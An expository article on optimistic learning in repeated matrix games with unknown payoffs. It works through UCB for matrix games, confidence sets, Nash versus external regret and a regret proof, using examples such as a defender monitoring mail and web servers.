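# Optimism in the face of uncertainty for learners in unknown games

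## Repeated games with unknown payoffs

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for making decisions with incomplete data. The decision maker finds the descriptions of the world that fit the data, picks the most favourable one, and acts as if it were true. The rule was developed for problems with one decision maker and chance, but it also applies to games, where several players affect each other's rewards without being told what the rewards are. Applying it to games takes some care, because the other players have no reason to help anyone learn.

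Intrusion detection is one of the applications that O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, list for games of this sort. Every night an intruder attacks either a company's mail server or its web server, and the defender has the staff to monitor only one of them closely. At the start neither side knows how likely a detection is for each pair of choices. Suppose the true probabilities are these:

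| | Attack on mail | Attack on web |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor mail | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Monitor web | 0 | 1 |

This table is the payoff matrix, A. Each entry is the expected reward of the defender, who chooses the row and wants a high number; the intruder chooses the column and wants a low one. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. (The four numbers come from an example in Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*; the servers are an addition.)

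If the defender monitors mail every night, the intruder will notice and attack the web server, and the detection rate will fall to 0.25. If the defender always monitors the web server, the intruder can attack mail and never be detected. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions. If it monitors mail with probability p, it detects a mail attack with probability 0.75p and a web attack with probability 0.25p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.75p. The first probability rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where both are 0.5. The intruder can keep the detection rate at 0.5 by attacking each server half the time, whichever server the defender monitors.

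So the defender can guarantee 0.5, and the intruder can hold the defender to 0.5. This number is the value of the game, v(A). Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal in every finite zero-sum game. The pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. If a matrix has an entry that is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, the players can reach the value without mixing, but this matrix has no such entry.

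In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, there is no longer a single value. Suppose two firms are choosing between plug standards A and B. If both choose A, the first firm earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both choose B, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2. If they choose differently, both earn nothing. Both choosing A and both choosing B are Nash equilibria, but the first firm earns more when both choose A. Each player still has a maximin value, which is the most it can guarantee itself on average whatever the others do. The first firm's maximin value is 2/3, which it gets by choosing A with probability 1/3 and B otherwise. In a zero-sum game, the maximin value equals the value of the game.

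### One learner and several slot machines

Without an opponent, the problem becomes the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner plays one of several slot machines each round, without knowing their average payouts, and tries to earn as much as possible over many rounds. A learner that always plays the machine with the best average so far can do badly, because it may stop playing a good machine after a few unlucky draws and so never correct its low estimate.

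An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner keeps an interval around each machine's average payoff, which narrows as the machine is played, and picks the machine whose interval has the highest upper end. Suppose machine X has averaged 0.6 over many plays, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.65, and machine Y has averaged 0.4 over a few plays, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.7. The learner plays Y. If Y's true average is close to 0.7, the learner earns well. If it is lower, further plays narrow the interval until its upper end drops below 0.65, and the learner goes back to X. The learner errs upwards because it keeps playing a machine it overestimates until the estimate is corrected, whereas it may never return to a machine it underestimates, so that error can last forever.

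Suppose every interval contains the true average. The best machine's true average is then no higher than its own upper bound, which is no higher than the upper bound of the machine the learner chose. So the learner's expected shortfall in that round is at most the width of the chosen machine's interval. Regret, the total shortfall against always playing the best machine, is therefore at most the sum of these widths over all rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats this bound as the basic statement of optimism.

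*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) introduced upper confidence bounds for the multi-armed bandit problem and proved that any rule that does well on every set of machines must have regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of plays. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) showed that playing the machine with the highest average reward plus a confidence term achieves logarithmic regret after any number of plays, not only in the limit.

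If two machines pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the bound of Auer and colleagues limits the worse machine to an average of about 1,030 of 100,000 plays, and so limits expected regret to about 308. Choosing at random would give an expected regret of 15,000.

### What an opponent changes

A bandit learner that is unsure about machine Y can play Y, but the defender only sees outcomes from the columns the intruder chooses. If the intruder never attacks the web server, the defender never sees an outcome from the right-hand column. Maiti and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can collect a reward from the rock column against a player who never plays rock. An opponent may also play some columns rarely rather than never. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, identifies this as the main obstacle to fast learning in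 larger games, since some columns are played far less often than others and the accuracy of the learner's estimates becomes very uneven.

The other change is that no row is best against every opponent. Monitoring mail is right against mail attacks but not web attacks, so the learner is looking for a good mixture, which depends on all four entries. Suppose the defender has the other three right but believes that monitoring mail catches a web attack with probability 0.55, when the truth is 0.25. It then calculates p = 5/6 instead of 2/3. An intruder who attacks the web server is now detected with probability 0.375, although the defender could have guaranteed 0.5.

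How bad this gets depends on how much the opponent knows. Zhang lets the opponent know the matrix, the whole history and the learner's mixed strategy for the coming round, but not the action the learner then draws from that strategy. A guarantee against such an opponent also holds against weaker ones, and UCB for matrix games, which directly extends the slot-machine rule, has a guarantee of this kind.

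Under bandit feedback, the learner sees a noisy reward after each round for the actions played and nothing about the other entries of the payoff matrix. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. With informed feedback, the learner also sees the opponent's action, as when two competing firms know at the end of the week what each of them offered. With uninformed feedback, it sees only the reward. Maiti and colleagues suggest ride-sharing firms as an example of the uninformed case, because a company sees the results of a rival's decisions on a given day without knowing exactly what the rival did.

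Uninformed feedback makes it hard to fill in the payoff table. Suppose the defender learns only whether it detected an attack, and the intruder picks servers by coin toss. After a thousand nights of monitoring mail, the detection rate will be close to 0.5, which is an average of the row's entries, 0.75 and 0.25, with weights that the intruder chose and could change tomorrow. To the defender, the game looks like a set of slot machines whose payouts change over time. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) treats the game this way and notes that a learner of this type need not even know that an opponent exists. An optimistic learner needs informed feedback to compute an interval for each entry of A.

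### Nash regret and external regret

With no best row to compare against, there is more than one reasonable way to measure how badly a learner has done. Nash regret uses the value of the game as the yardstick. If rₜ is the reward in round t, then after T rounds

Nash regret = T · v(A) − E[r₁ + … + r_T].

External regret is the most the learner could have earned by playing a single row in every round against the same sequence of opponent moves, minus what it earned in expectation.

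Nash regret never exceeds external regret. Let p* be the learner's equilibrium strategy. Whatever the opponent does, p* earns at least v(A) in expectation each round, so it would have earned at least T · v(A) over T rounds. Because p* is a mixture of rows, its total is a weighted average of the totals that the individual rows would have earned, so the best single row would have earned at least T · v(A) too. Subtracting the learner's actual reward from both the best row's total and T · v(A) gives the inequality.

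Here are a thousand nights on which the intruder, unwisely, always attacks the mail server:

| Defender's strategy | Expected detections | Nash regret | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| Always monitor mail | 750 | −250 | 0 |
| Always monitor web | 0 | 500 | 750 |

*Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) rejects Nash regret because it can become negative, as in the table, and fall without limit against a weak opponent. A bound on its growth then doesn't distinguish a learner that exploits the weakness from one that merely plays the equilibrium. The equilibrium mixture in the first row has zero Nash regret, but it made 250 fewer detections than it could have.

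Maiti and colleagues argue against judging a learner by external regret. They show that in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can push a learner's external regret up to order √T while giving the learner a reward that exceeds the value of the game by an amount proportional to T. In their analogy, a firm that tries to maximise its rival's regret ends up with 25% of a market that it could have split evenly. They also point out that the best action in hindsight is an unreliable baseline when the opponent adapts. For example, "always monitor mail" would have caught 750 attacks only if the intruder had kept attacking mail after noticing the monitoring.

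Both points seem right, and they bear on different goals. Nash regret is the natural measure for a learner whose first concern is to avoid being exploited while it is still ignorant of the game, and most of the guarantees for optimistic play in zero-sum games use it. It doesn't reward a learner for spotting a weak opponent. The choice of measure also affects which rates are achievable. With informed feedback, Zhang's algorithm keeps Nash regret to order log² T on any fixed matrix, whereas Maiti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match that kind of rate for external regret, even in 2×2 games.

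Ito and colleagues add a weaker benchmark, the best payoff a player can guarantee without randomizing, which is 0.25 a night for the defender. Regret against this benchmark is never larger than Nash regret, and the two are equal whenever the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. If the opponent has only one action, all of these measures equal the ordinary regret of the slot-machine problem.

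External regret is useful in self-play, where all players run the same learning algorithm, because in a two-player zero-sum game it bounds the Nash gap of the players' average strategies. The Nash gap is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone. Adding the two players' external regrets cancels the rewards they earned, because one player's reward is the other's loss. As Ito and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper, the sum divided by the number of rounds T equals the amount the row player could gain by replying optimally to the column player's average strategy, plus the amount the column player could gain in the same way. Both amounts are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and the Nash gap is at most their sum. So if each player has an external regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, the Nash gap of their average strategies is at most 0.02. Nash regret gives no such bound, because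 two players whose rewards match the value of the game have no Nash regret, however exploitable their strategies are.

### Two other uses of "optimistic"

In the same literature, "optimistic" also describes algorithms that assume the next round is predictable, even when they forecast high losses. Hedge, a standard algorithm for repeated games, shifts probability away from actions with high past losses by multiplying each action's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its latest loss. Optimistic Hedge adds a forecast that the next round's losses will be similar to the last round's. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) analyses an update that replaces the loss ℓₜ in the exponent with 2ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, so an action whose loss rose from 0.2 to 0.5 is treated as if it had lost 0.8. Optimistic gradient methods use the same kind of forecast.

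That trust helps in self-play, where everyone moves in small steps and the losses change slowly. Ha proves that each player's external regret then stays below a constant, however long the game runs. But the players in this setting see the expected loss of every action after every round, including actions they did not play. They keep no confidence intervals and do not assume favorable values for unknown payoffs.

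The third meaning of optimism comes from teams of learners that share a reward and act independently. Suppose two teammates each choose "lift" or "wait". If both lift, the team earns 10; if only one lifts, it loses 30; if both wait, it earns 5. A learner that averages its results against a teammate choosing at random will rate lifting at −10 and waiting at −12.5, but if the teammate waits slightly more often than it lifts, the order reverses. An optimistic learner rates each action by the best result it has ever produced, assuming that bad results came from its teammate's mistakes, which will stop. Two optimistic learners both rate lifting at 10 and waiting at 5, so they lift together.

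This optimism is about the other players' behaviour, whereas the UCB learner's is about the payoffs. The UCB learner also corrects itself, because its confidence intervals narrow as data arrive. Here the best result on record can only go up, so with noisy rewards one lucky draw can mislead the team permanently. Against an opponent this optimism would be reckless, because the defender would rate monitoring the web server at 1 and the intruder would attack mail every night.

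## Building a confidence set over the payoffs

An optimistic learner needs to know which games are consistent with its data. The defender can count nights and detections for each of the four pairs of monitored server and attacked server. After a web attack on a night when it monitored mail, the defender updates only that pair's counts, adding one night and, if it detected the attack, one detection. Dividing detections by nights gives an estimate of each pair's payoff.

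An average over a few nights can be far off, so the learner attaches a confidence radius to it. For a game with n rows and m columns, O'Donoghue and colleagues use

radius = √(2 log(2T²nm) / count),

where log is the natural logarithm and the count is the number of times that pair of actions has occurred. They assume that expected payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no likelier than under a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

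The formula comes from two steps. First, the average of a fixed number of such rewards falls more than √(2 log(1/δ) / count) below the true payoff with probability at most δ, and the same holds for errors upwards. Second, a union bound extends this to every interval in every round, since the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sum covers every possible count because the players' choices depend on earlier rewards, which makes the count in any given round random. There are nm entries, up to T counts for each, and two directions of error, so the total is at most 2Tnmδ. Setting δ = 1/(2T²nm) reduces this to 1/T. In a game of 1,000 rounds, every true payoff therefore stays inside its interval in every round with probability at least 99.9%.

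For a 3×3 game with T = 1000, the radius shrinks like this:

| Observations of the pair | Radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.78 |
| 10 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |

After 100 observations, an interval with the same 99.9% guarantee for one entry at one moment would have radius 0.39. Covering nine entries for the whole game increases the radius only to 0.58, because the number of intervals that could fail enters the radius through a logarithm.

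Still, these intervals are wide for payoffs between 0 and 1. An entry that averages 0.5 needs 134 observations before its upper bound drops below 1, and nine such entries would need 1,206, more than the number of rounds in the game. So for much of the game, almost all entries in the most favourable plausible matrix are at or above 1, and the learner's choices depend more on how often it has observed each entry than on the payoffs. The learner can identify bad entries sooner, because the upper bound of an entry that averages 0.1 drops below 1 after only 42 observations.

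Some of this width is avoidable. If the rewards themselves lie between 0 and 1, as with a detection that either happens or doesn't, Hoeffding's inequality halves the radius, and the 134 observations become 34. Ito and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, avoid the sum over counts. They construct a quantity that starts at 1, does not grow on average, and becomes large whenever an average is far from its true payoff. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever exceeds 1/δ. The resulting radius, √((4 log(1/δ) + 2 log(1 + count)) / count), is valid for all rounds at once and does not depend on a horizon T. Without the generous rounding in the last line of their proof, and with the same 0.1% chance of failure over all nine entries, the radius in the 3×3 game would be 0.48 after 100 observations and 0.16 after 1,000.

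The confidence set contains every matrix whose entries all lie inside their intervals. It is a box with one dimension per entry, and the corner where every entry takes its upper bound is the matrix U. In a general-sum game, each pair of actions has two payoffs, one per player. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, put an interval of the same form around each payoff and call the resulting set the set of statistically plausible games. In their setting both players see both rewards, so they can compute the same set.

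### Entries without data

Since the opponent picks the column, some entries may stay empty for a long time or forever. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an unseen entry an average of 0 and a count of 1. Its upper bound is then 5.78 in the 3×3 game, which is certainly above the true payoff. Ito and colleagues enter 1, the highest payoff on their scale.

Two players who cooperate in the learning can deliberately fill in the payoff table, but a defender can't arrange this with an intruder. In *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026) have both players run the same algorithm and clip their mixed strategies so that both keep exploring.

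The learner must see the opponent's action to know which box to update, but sometimes a summary of the others' actions is enough. Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs*, point out that a driver's travel time depends on the other drivers only through the traffic on each road, so the driver needs to see the traffic levels but not the other drivers' routes.

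### Rebuilding when a count doubles

Every observation changes an interval, so the learner could rebuild the set and solve for a new strategy in every round. Many optimistic learners instead keep their strategy until some pair of actions has occurred as often in the current epoch as in all earlier epochs together, and then rebuild the set. The rule comes from UCRL2, an algorithm for a single decision maker in a changing environment. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2. Tossou and colleagues apply the rule to games.

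Waiting saves a lot of computation. With S states and A actions, *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) bounds the number of epochs by SA(log₂(T/SA) + 1). A repeated 3×3 game has one state and nine pairs of actions, so the learner rebuilds the set at most about 70 times in 1,000 rounds and about 160 times in a million. The loss of accuracy is modest. The count of a pair at most doubles within an epoch and the radius shrinks with the square root of the count, so a radius from the start of the epoch is at most 1.41 times as wide as a fresh one.

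Under the doubling rule, a poor pair of actions that has occurred 200 times can occur 200 more times before the learner reconsiders. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares doubling with a rule that ends epochs sooner, again for a single decision maker. Under the second rule, the learner eventually visits a rarely used state-action pair at most once per epoch.

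### One observation, many entries

In a game with 100 actions on each side, the payoff table has 10,000 entries, and a learner that estimates each one separately will have almost no data on any of them most of the time. If the payoffs follow a pattern, observing one pair of actions also gives the learner information about others.

In Xiang and colleagues' model, two hotels set prices each day, and the payoff of a pair of prices is a weighted sum of observed facts such as party size and booking lead time. The learner estimates the weights, so a booking for a family of five also helps it predict payoffs from couples on later days. But each pair of prices has its own weights, so the learner can't use data from one pair to estimate the payoffs of another.

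In a bilinear game, the payoffs of different action pairs depend on the same unknown d₁×d₂ matrix A. Each row action is a list x of d₁ numbers, each column action is a list y of d₂ numbers, and the expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum of all entries of A, each multiplied by one number from x and one from y. However many actions there are, the learner only has to estimate the d₁d₂ entries of A. Every reward is a noisy weighted sum of these entries, so estimating them is a linear regression problem.

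Maximin-LinUCB, an algorithm from Ito and colleagues, builds its confidence set from this regression:

1. Write the weights of round s as one long vector aₛ, and estimate A by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Call the estimate Â.
2. Keep the matrix V = λI + Σ aₛaₛᵀ, which records how much data there is in each direction.
3. Keep every matrix A′ for which the vector e of differences between A′ and Â satisfies √(eᵀVe) ≤ β, where β = √(λd₁d₂) + √(2 log(1/δ) + d₁d₂ log(1 + t/(λd₁d₂))) after t rounds.

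The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions the data cover and wide in the others. The radius for a pair of actions with weight vector a is β√(aᵀV⁻¹a).

Suppose each side has 100 actions but d₁ = d₂ = 3, and 100,000 rounds are spread evenly over the nine directions. With λ = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the radius is at most about 0.13 for every pair of actions, including pairs that were never played. If each pair were estimated separately from ten observations, O'Donoghue and colleagues' formula would give a radius of 2.57, which is too wide to be useful.

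The gain depends on the payoffs actually following the pattern. In an ordinary 3×3 game, where the nine payoffs are unrelated, the ellipsoid gives a radius just over 1 after 100 observations of a pair, compared with 0.58 for the box. The opponent also partly controls which data the learner collects. If it always plays the same y, the learner only gets data in directions that involve this y.

Sessa and colleagues assume only that the payoff function is smooth, so that similar outcomes have similar payoffs. They model this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel k gives the correlation between the payoffs of two outcomes, from 1 for the same outcome towards 0 for very different ones. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every outcome, including those not yet observed. The upper bound is μ + βσ.

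In one of their experiments, both players have 30 actions, the noise has variance 1, and the kernel is exp(−s²/72), where s is the distance between two cells of the table. A single observation lowers σ from 1 to 0.71 at the cell itself and to 0.87 at a cell three rows and four columns away. It has almost no effect twenty cells away.

The multiplier is β = B + √(2(γ + log(2/δ))), where B limits how rough the payoff function may be and γ is the most information the observations so far could have given about it. For kernels of this shape, γ grows only like (log T)^(d+1), where d is the total number of coordinates in all players' actions. The bound is therefore good for a few players whose actions have few coordinates, and it gets worse as players are added.

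Sessa and colleagues ran this experiment for 200 rounds, so the learner could visit at most 200 of the 900 cells. Their algorithm GP-MW, which uses these upper bounds in a Hedge-style update, still had clearly lower regret than Exp3.P, a standard bandit algorithm that ignores the opponent's actions. But they gave GP-MW the same kernel that had generated the games, so the result shows how much it helps to know the smoothness correctly and leaves open how much a wrong kernel would hurt.

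Bounds on payoffs also bound how far a combination of actions is from equilibrium. Han, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *No-Regret Learning of Nash Equilibrium for Black-Box Games via Gaussian Processes*, consider an analyst who can query any combination of actions in a simulator and see every player's noisy payoff. Suppose the bounds show that a player's payoff from a combination is at most 0.5 and that its best alternative is worth at least 0.7. The player would gain at least 0.2 by deviating, so the analyst can rule out that combination. The method looks for combinations where the players' total gain from deviating is zero. Rock-paper-scissors has no such combination unless the players mix, so for games like it the mixed strategies themselves would have to serve as the actions.

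Games with several moves offer one more kind of structure. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) estimates a game from simulations both as a table of complete strategies and as a tree of moves. Under the paper's assumptions, the tree gives a smaller worst-case payoff error with high probability.

### What a payoff error does to the solution

Suppose every entry of an estimated matrix Â is within ε of the corresponding entry of the true matrix A. For any fixed pair of mixed strategies, the expected reward is a weighted average of entries, so it differs by at most ε between the two matrices. Let v denote the value of a zero-sum game, and let p be an optimal strategy for the learner in Â. Against any opponent, p has an expected reward of at least v(Â) in Â, and therefore at least v(Â) − ε in the true game, so v(A) ≥ v(Â) − ε. The same argument with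 the matrices swapped gives v(Â) ≥ v(A) − ε, so the two values differ by at most ε.

The defender believed that monitoring mail catches 55% of web attacks, but it actually catches 25%, so one entry was off by 0.3. The value of its imagined game is 0.625, which is 0.125 higher than the true value of 0.5.

If every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game. When a player deviates, the new strategy is worth at most ε more in the true game than in the estimated game, and the original strategy is worth at most ε less. The deviation gains nothing in the estimated game, so it gains at most 2ε in the true game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) states this as a lemma for games with any number of players, zero-sum or not. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*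 (2019) shows that the bound becomes 2ε + γ if the strategies are only a γ-approximate equilibrium of the estimated game.

If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, the 2ε-approximate equilibria of the estimated game include every exact equilibrium of the true game. Each of them is also at worst a 4ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, combines these bounds with a sample size. To get every payoff within ε with probability 1 − δ, an analyst needs c² log(2N/δ)/(2ε²) samples of each combination of actions, where N is the number of payoffs and c is 1 for rewards between 0 and 1. For nine payoffs, ε = 0.025 and 95% confidence, this is about 4,700 samples per combination, or 42,000 in all, which is enough to find a 0.05-approximate equilibrium.

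An analyst with a simulator can collect those samples evenly, but a learner facing an opponent has wide intervals in some columns and narrow ones in others. A bound based on the worst entry is then too pessimistic, because an error in one entry matters only in proportion to how often the strategies being evaluated play that pair of actions.

In general-sum games, a small change in the payoffs can cause a large change in the equilibrium payoffs. Suppose each of two firms earns 1 if the other shares its data, and earns another 0.01 by sharing its own. Both share, and each earns 1.01. If sharing instead costs 0.01, each firm does better by withholding whatever the other does, so both withhold and earn 0. No payoff changed by more than 0.02, but the equilibrium payoff fell by 1.01. An appendix of *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*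 (2020) makes the same point for a broader kind of equilibrium in which a shared signal may coordinate the players. The 2ε bound still holds, since sharing remains an approximate equilibrium of the second game: a firm gains only 0.01 by withholding. Approximate equilibria are stable under small errors, but exact equilibrium payoffs are not, which is a serious problem for optimism outside zero-sum games.

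### Payoffs inferred from play alone

Sometimes an observer sees the players' actions but never their rewards. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) assume that two players repeatedly draw their actions from a fixed equilibrium of an unknown game with n actions each. The observer wants the feasible payoff set, which contains every pair of payoff matrices that would make this behaviour an equilibrium. Their procedure counts how often each action occurs and returns all pairs of matrices for which the observed frequencies form an equilibrium, a set described by linear inequalities.

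With exact equilibria the task can be impossible. Suppose the column player always plays column 1. If the row player always plays row 2, then row 2 must be at least as good as row 1 against that column. If the row player instead plays row 1 once in a million rounds on average, the two rows must be equally good, because a player in equilibrium only mixes between actions that earn the same. The sets of payoff matrices consistent with these two behaviours are far apart, but telling the behaviours apart takes on the order of a million observations. Row 1 could be played even more rarely, so no fixed number of observations is always enough.

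Barbara and colleagues prove how many observations an observer needs to find the set to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the rates are the same for zero-sum and general-sum games:

| What the players do | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium, no further condition | No finite number is always enough |
| Exact equilibrium, every action in use has probability at least π | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
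| α-approximate equilibrium, small ε | (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) |

In the second row, the first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use at all, and the second is the number needed to estimate their probabilities. In the third row, the tolerance α absorbs the effect of very rare actions, so the problem becomes solvable, but players who are ten times closer to equilibrium require ten times as many observations. Barbara and colleagues get a factor of 1/α, where a simple argument would give 1/α², by showing that the error depends on groups of actions with total probability at most α/2, whose observed frequencies vary little.

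Unlike the box and the ellipsoid, this set does not shrink to a single game as data accumulate. A matrix of zeros makes any behaviour an equilibrium, as Barbara and colleagues note, and so does any other constant matrix. An optimistic learner would pick the matrix with the highest possible payoff in every entry, which makes all strategies equally good, and would learn nothing about how to play. It must observe some rewards, or have outside knowledge such as the symmetry of the game, to narrow the set. The rates also assume that the players' strategies stay fixed, which rules out opponents who are still learning.

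## Playing the best-case game in zero-sum games

A learner with an upper bound for every entry of the payoff table still has to turn the bounds into a way of playing. UCB for matrix games, the algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues, treats the matrix of upper bounds U as the true game. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner adds the confidence radius to the average of each entry, which gives U.
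2. It computes a mixed strategy that is optimal for the row player in U.
3. It draws a row from this strategy, sees the opponent's column and the reward, and updates the count and the average for that pair.

The optimism covers only the payoffs. In step 2 the learner assumes that the opponent will reply as well as possible, so it looks for the mixture whose worst column is as good as it can be. This search is a linear program, which the lecture notes *Non-cooperative games* write with the guaranteed reward v as an extra unknown:

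maximise v, subject to p₁U₁ⱼ + … + pₙUₙⱼ ≥ v for every column j, p₁ + … + pₙ = 1, and every pᵢ ≥ 0.

Each column has one constraint, which requires the mixture p to earn at least v when the opponent plays that column. At the solution, v is the value of U.

### Why the upper bounds form the best case

The confidence set contains infinitely many games, and an optimistic learner must find the most favourable one. In a zero-sum game, the natural criterion is the value. Raising an entry of the matrix never lowers the value, so the search is trivial.

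Raising entries of a payoff matrix never lowers the game's value to the row player. Suppose every entry of B is at least as high as the corresponding entry of A, and the row player uses its optimal strategy for A in the game B. Against any opponent, its expected reward is a weighted average of entries with nonnegative weights, so it is at least as high in B as in A, where it is at least v(A). The row player can therefore guarantee v(A) in B, so v(B) ≥ v(A). Every matrix in the confidence set is at most U entry by entry, so none has a higher value than U.

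Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, list this monotonicity among the well-known properties of zero-sum games. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, give a short proof and add that raising every entry by a constant c raises the value by c. This shift does not change the optimal strategies.

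General-sum games have no such property. In the earlier example, two firms each gain 0.01 by sharing their own data, so both share and earn 1.01. If each firm's payoffs for withholding its data rise by 0.02, withholding becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both withhold and earn 0.02. Both firms are far worse off in equilibrium, even though the change lowered none of the game's payoffs.

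### One round by hand

Here is a 2×2 game in which the learner's estimates happen to equal the true payoffs, with the confidence radius after each:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |

In a game of 100,000 rounds, the radius formula of O'Donoghue and colleagues gives a radius of 0.1 after about 5,000 observations of a pair and 0.2 after about 1,250.

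In the true game the row player should play row 1 with probability 1/3, which earns 0.4 against either column. The learner solves U instead, whose rows are (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6). If it plays row 1 with probability p, its expected payoff under U is 0.5 + 0.2p against column 1 and 0.6 − 0.2p against column 2. These are equal at p = 1/4, so the learner plays row 1 with that probability and expects 0.55 against either column. In the true game this mixture earns 0.375 against column 1 and 0.425 against column 2. An opponent who knows the game plays column 1, and the learner earns 0.025 less than the game's value.

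The opponent can't collect this gain without giving the learner data. When it plays column 1, the learner observes row 2 against column 1 in three rounds out of four, and that entry is one of the two with a wide interval. If the radius of that entry alone fell to 0.1, the learner would play row 1 with probability 0.4. Its guarantee would rise to 0.38, and the opponent's best reply would become column 2. Playing column 2 would then narrow the other wide interval. Once all four radii are equal, U is the true matrix plus a constant, and the learner plays the equilibrium exactly, even if that constant is large. The harm therefore comes from uneven intervals, which change the differences between payoffs.

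### The regret bound, line by line

Let pₜ be the learner's mixed strategy in round t, qₜ the opponent's, and Uₜ the current matrix of upper bounds. We assume for now that every true payoff lies inside its interval in every round.

1. **Optimism.** Since Uₜ is at least as high as A in every entry, v(A) ≤ v(Uₜ).
2. **Best response.** The strategy pₜ earns at least v(Uₜ) in the game Uₜ against every opponent strategy, including the one the opponent actually uses, so v(Uₜ) ≤ pₜᵀUₜqₜ.
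3. **Loss in one round.** Subtracting the learner's true expected reward pₜᵀAqₜ gives v(A) − pₜᵀAqₜ ≤ pₜᵀ(Uₜ − A)qₜ. The right-hand side is the amount by which Uₜ overstates the payoff of the pair that occurs, averaged over the two players' random draws. That overstatement is a matter of the radius.
4. **Sum over counts.** The radius of a pair shrinks like 1/√k as its count k grows. A pair that occurs N times therefore contributes an amount proportional to √N in total. The counts of all nm pairs add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are equal, which makes it at most √(nmT).

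The intervals all hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T. If one fails, the learner can lose at most 1 per round, or T in total, so failures add at most 1 to the expected regret. O'Donoghue and colleagues arrive at

Nash regret ≤ 1 + 2√(nmT log(2nmT²)).

Two steps of the proof don't justify the constant 2 in front of the square root. Step 3 sets the overstatement equal to one radius, but an average can lie one radius above the true payoff, so the upper bound can lie two radii above it. The proof also bounds the sum of the radii over N occurrences by √(4N log(2nmT²)), but the sum is close to √(8N log(2nmT²)) for large N. Correcting both steps changes the constant to 4√2, or about 5.7, and leaves the growth with n, m and T the same.

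The constant matters for games of ordinary length. Over 100,000 nights of the server game, the equilibrium would give the defender 50,000 detections. The printed bound limits the shortfall to about 6,300 detections, and the corrected bound limits it to about 17,900. Using the halved radius from Hoeffding's inequality lowers the corrected figure to about 9,000. Over 1,000 nights, the corrected bound for the original radius exceeds 1,000, so it gives no guarantee.

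All these figures are upper bounds, and the actual loss can be far lower. In the round worked above, the loss against column 1 was 0.025. The learner expected 0.55 and earned 0.375, so the right-hand side of step 3 is 0.175, seven times the loss. The difference of 0.15 is the amount by which v(U) exceeds v(A), and it enters the bound in step 1 of the proof.

### Why the opponent doesn't matter

The proof uses no property of qₜ. Step 2 holds even if the opponent knows A and the learner's mixed strategy for the coming round. The opponent's choices affect only which counts grow, and the counts add up to T whatever it plays.

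This also handles an opponent who withholds a column. The learner may remain wrong about that column forever, but a wrong entry hurts the learner only in rounds when the opponent plays the column, and each such round makes the entry more accurate.

The bound still holds when the opponent is not hostile, or not a player at all, provided the learner sees afterwards which column was picked. O'Donoghue and colleagues give two examples in which "nature" picks the column by a process that may change over time. In one, a driver must choose a route without knowing the day's road conditions. In the other, doctors in a clinical trial learn some characteristic of a patient only after the treatment.

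### A weaker bound than Exp3's

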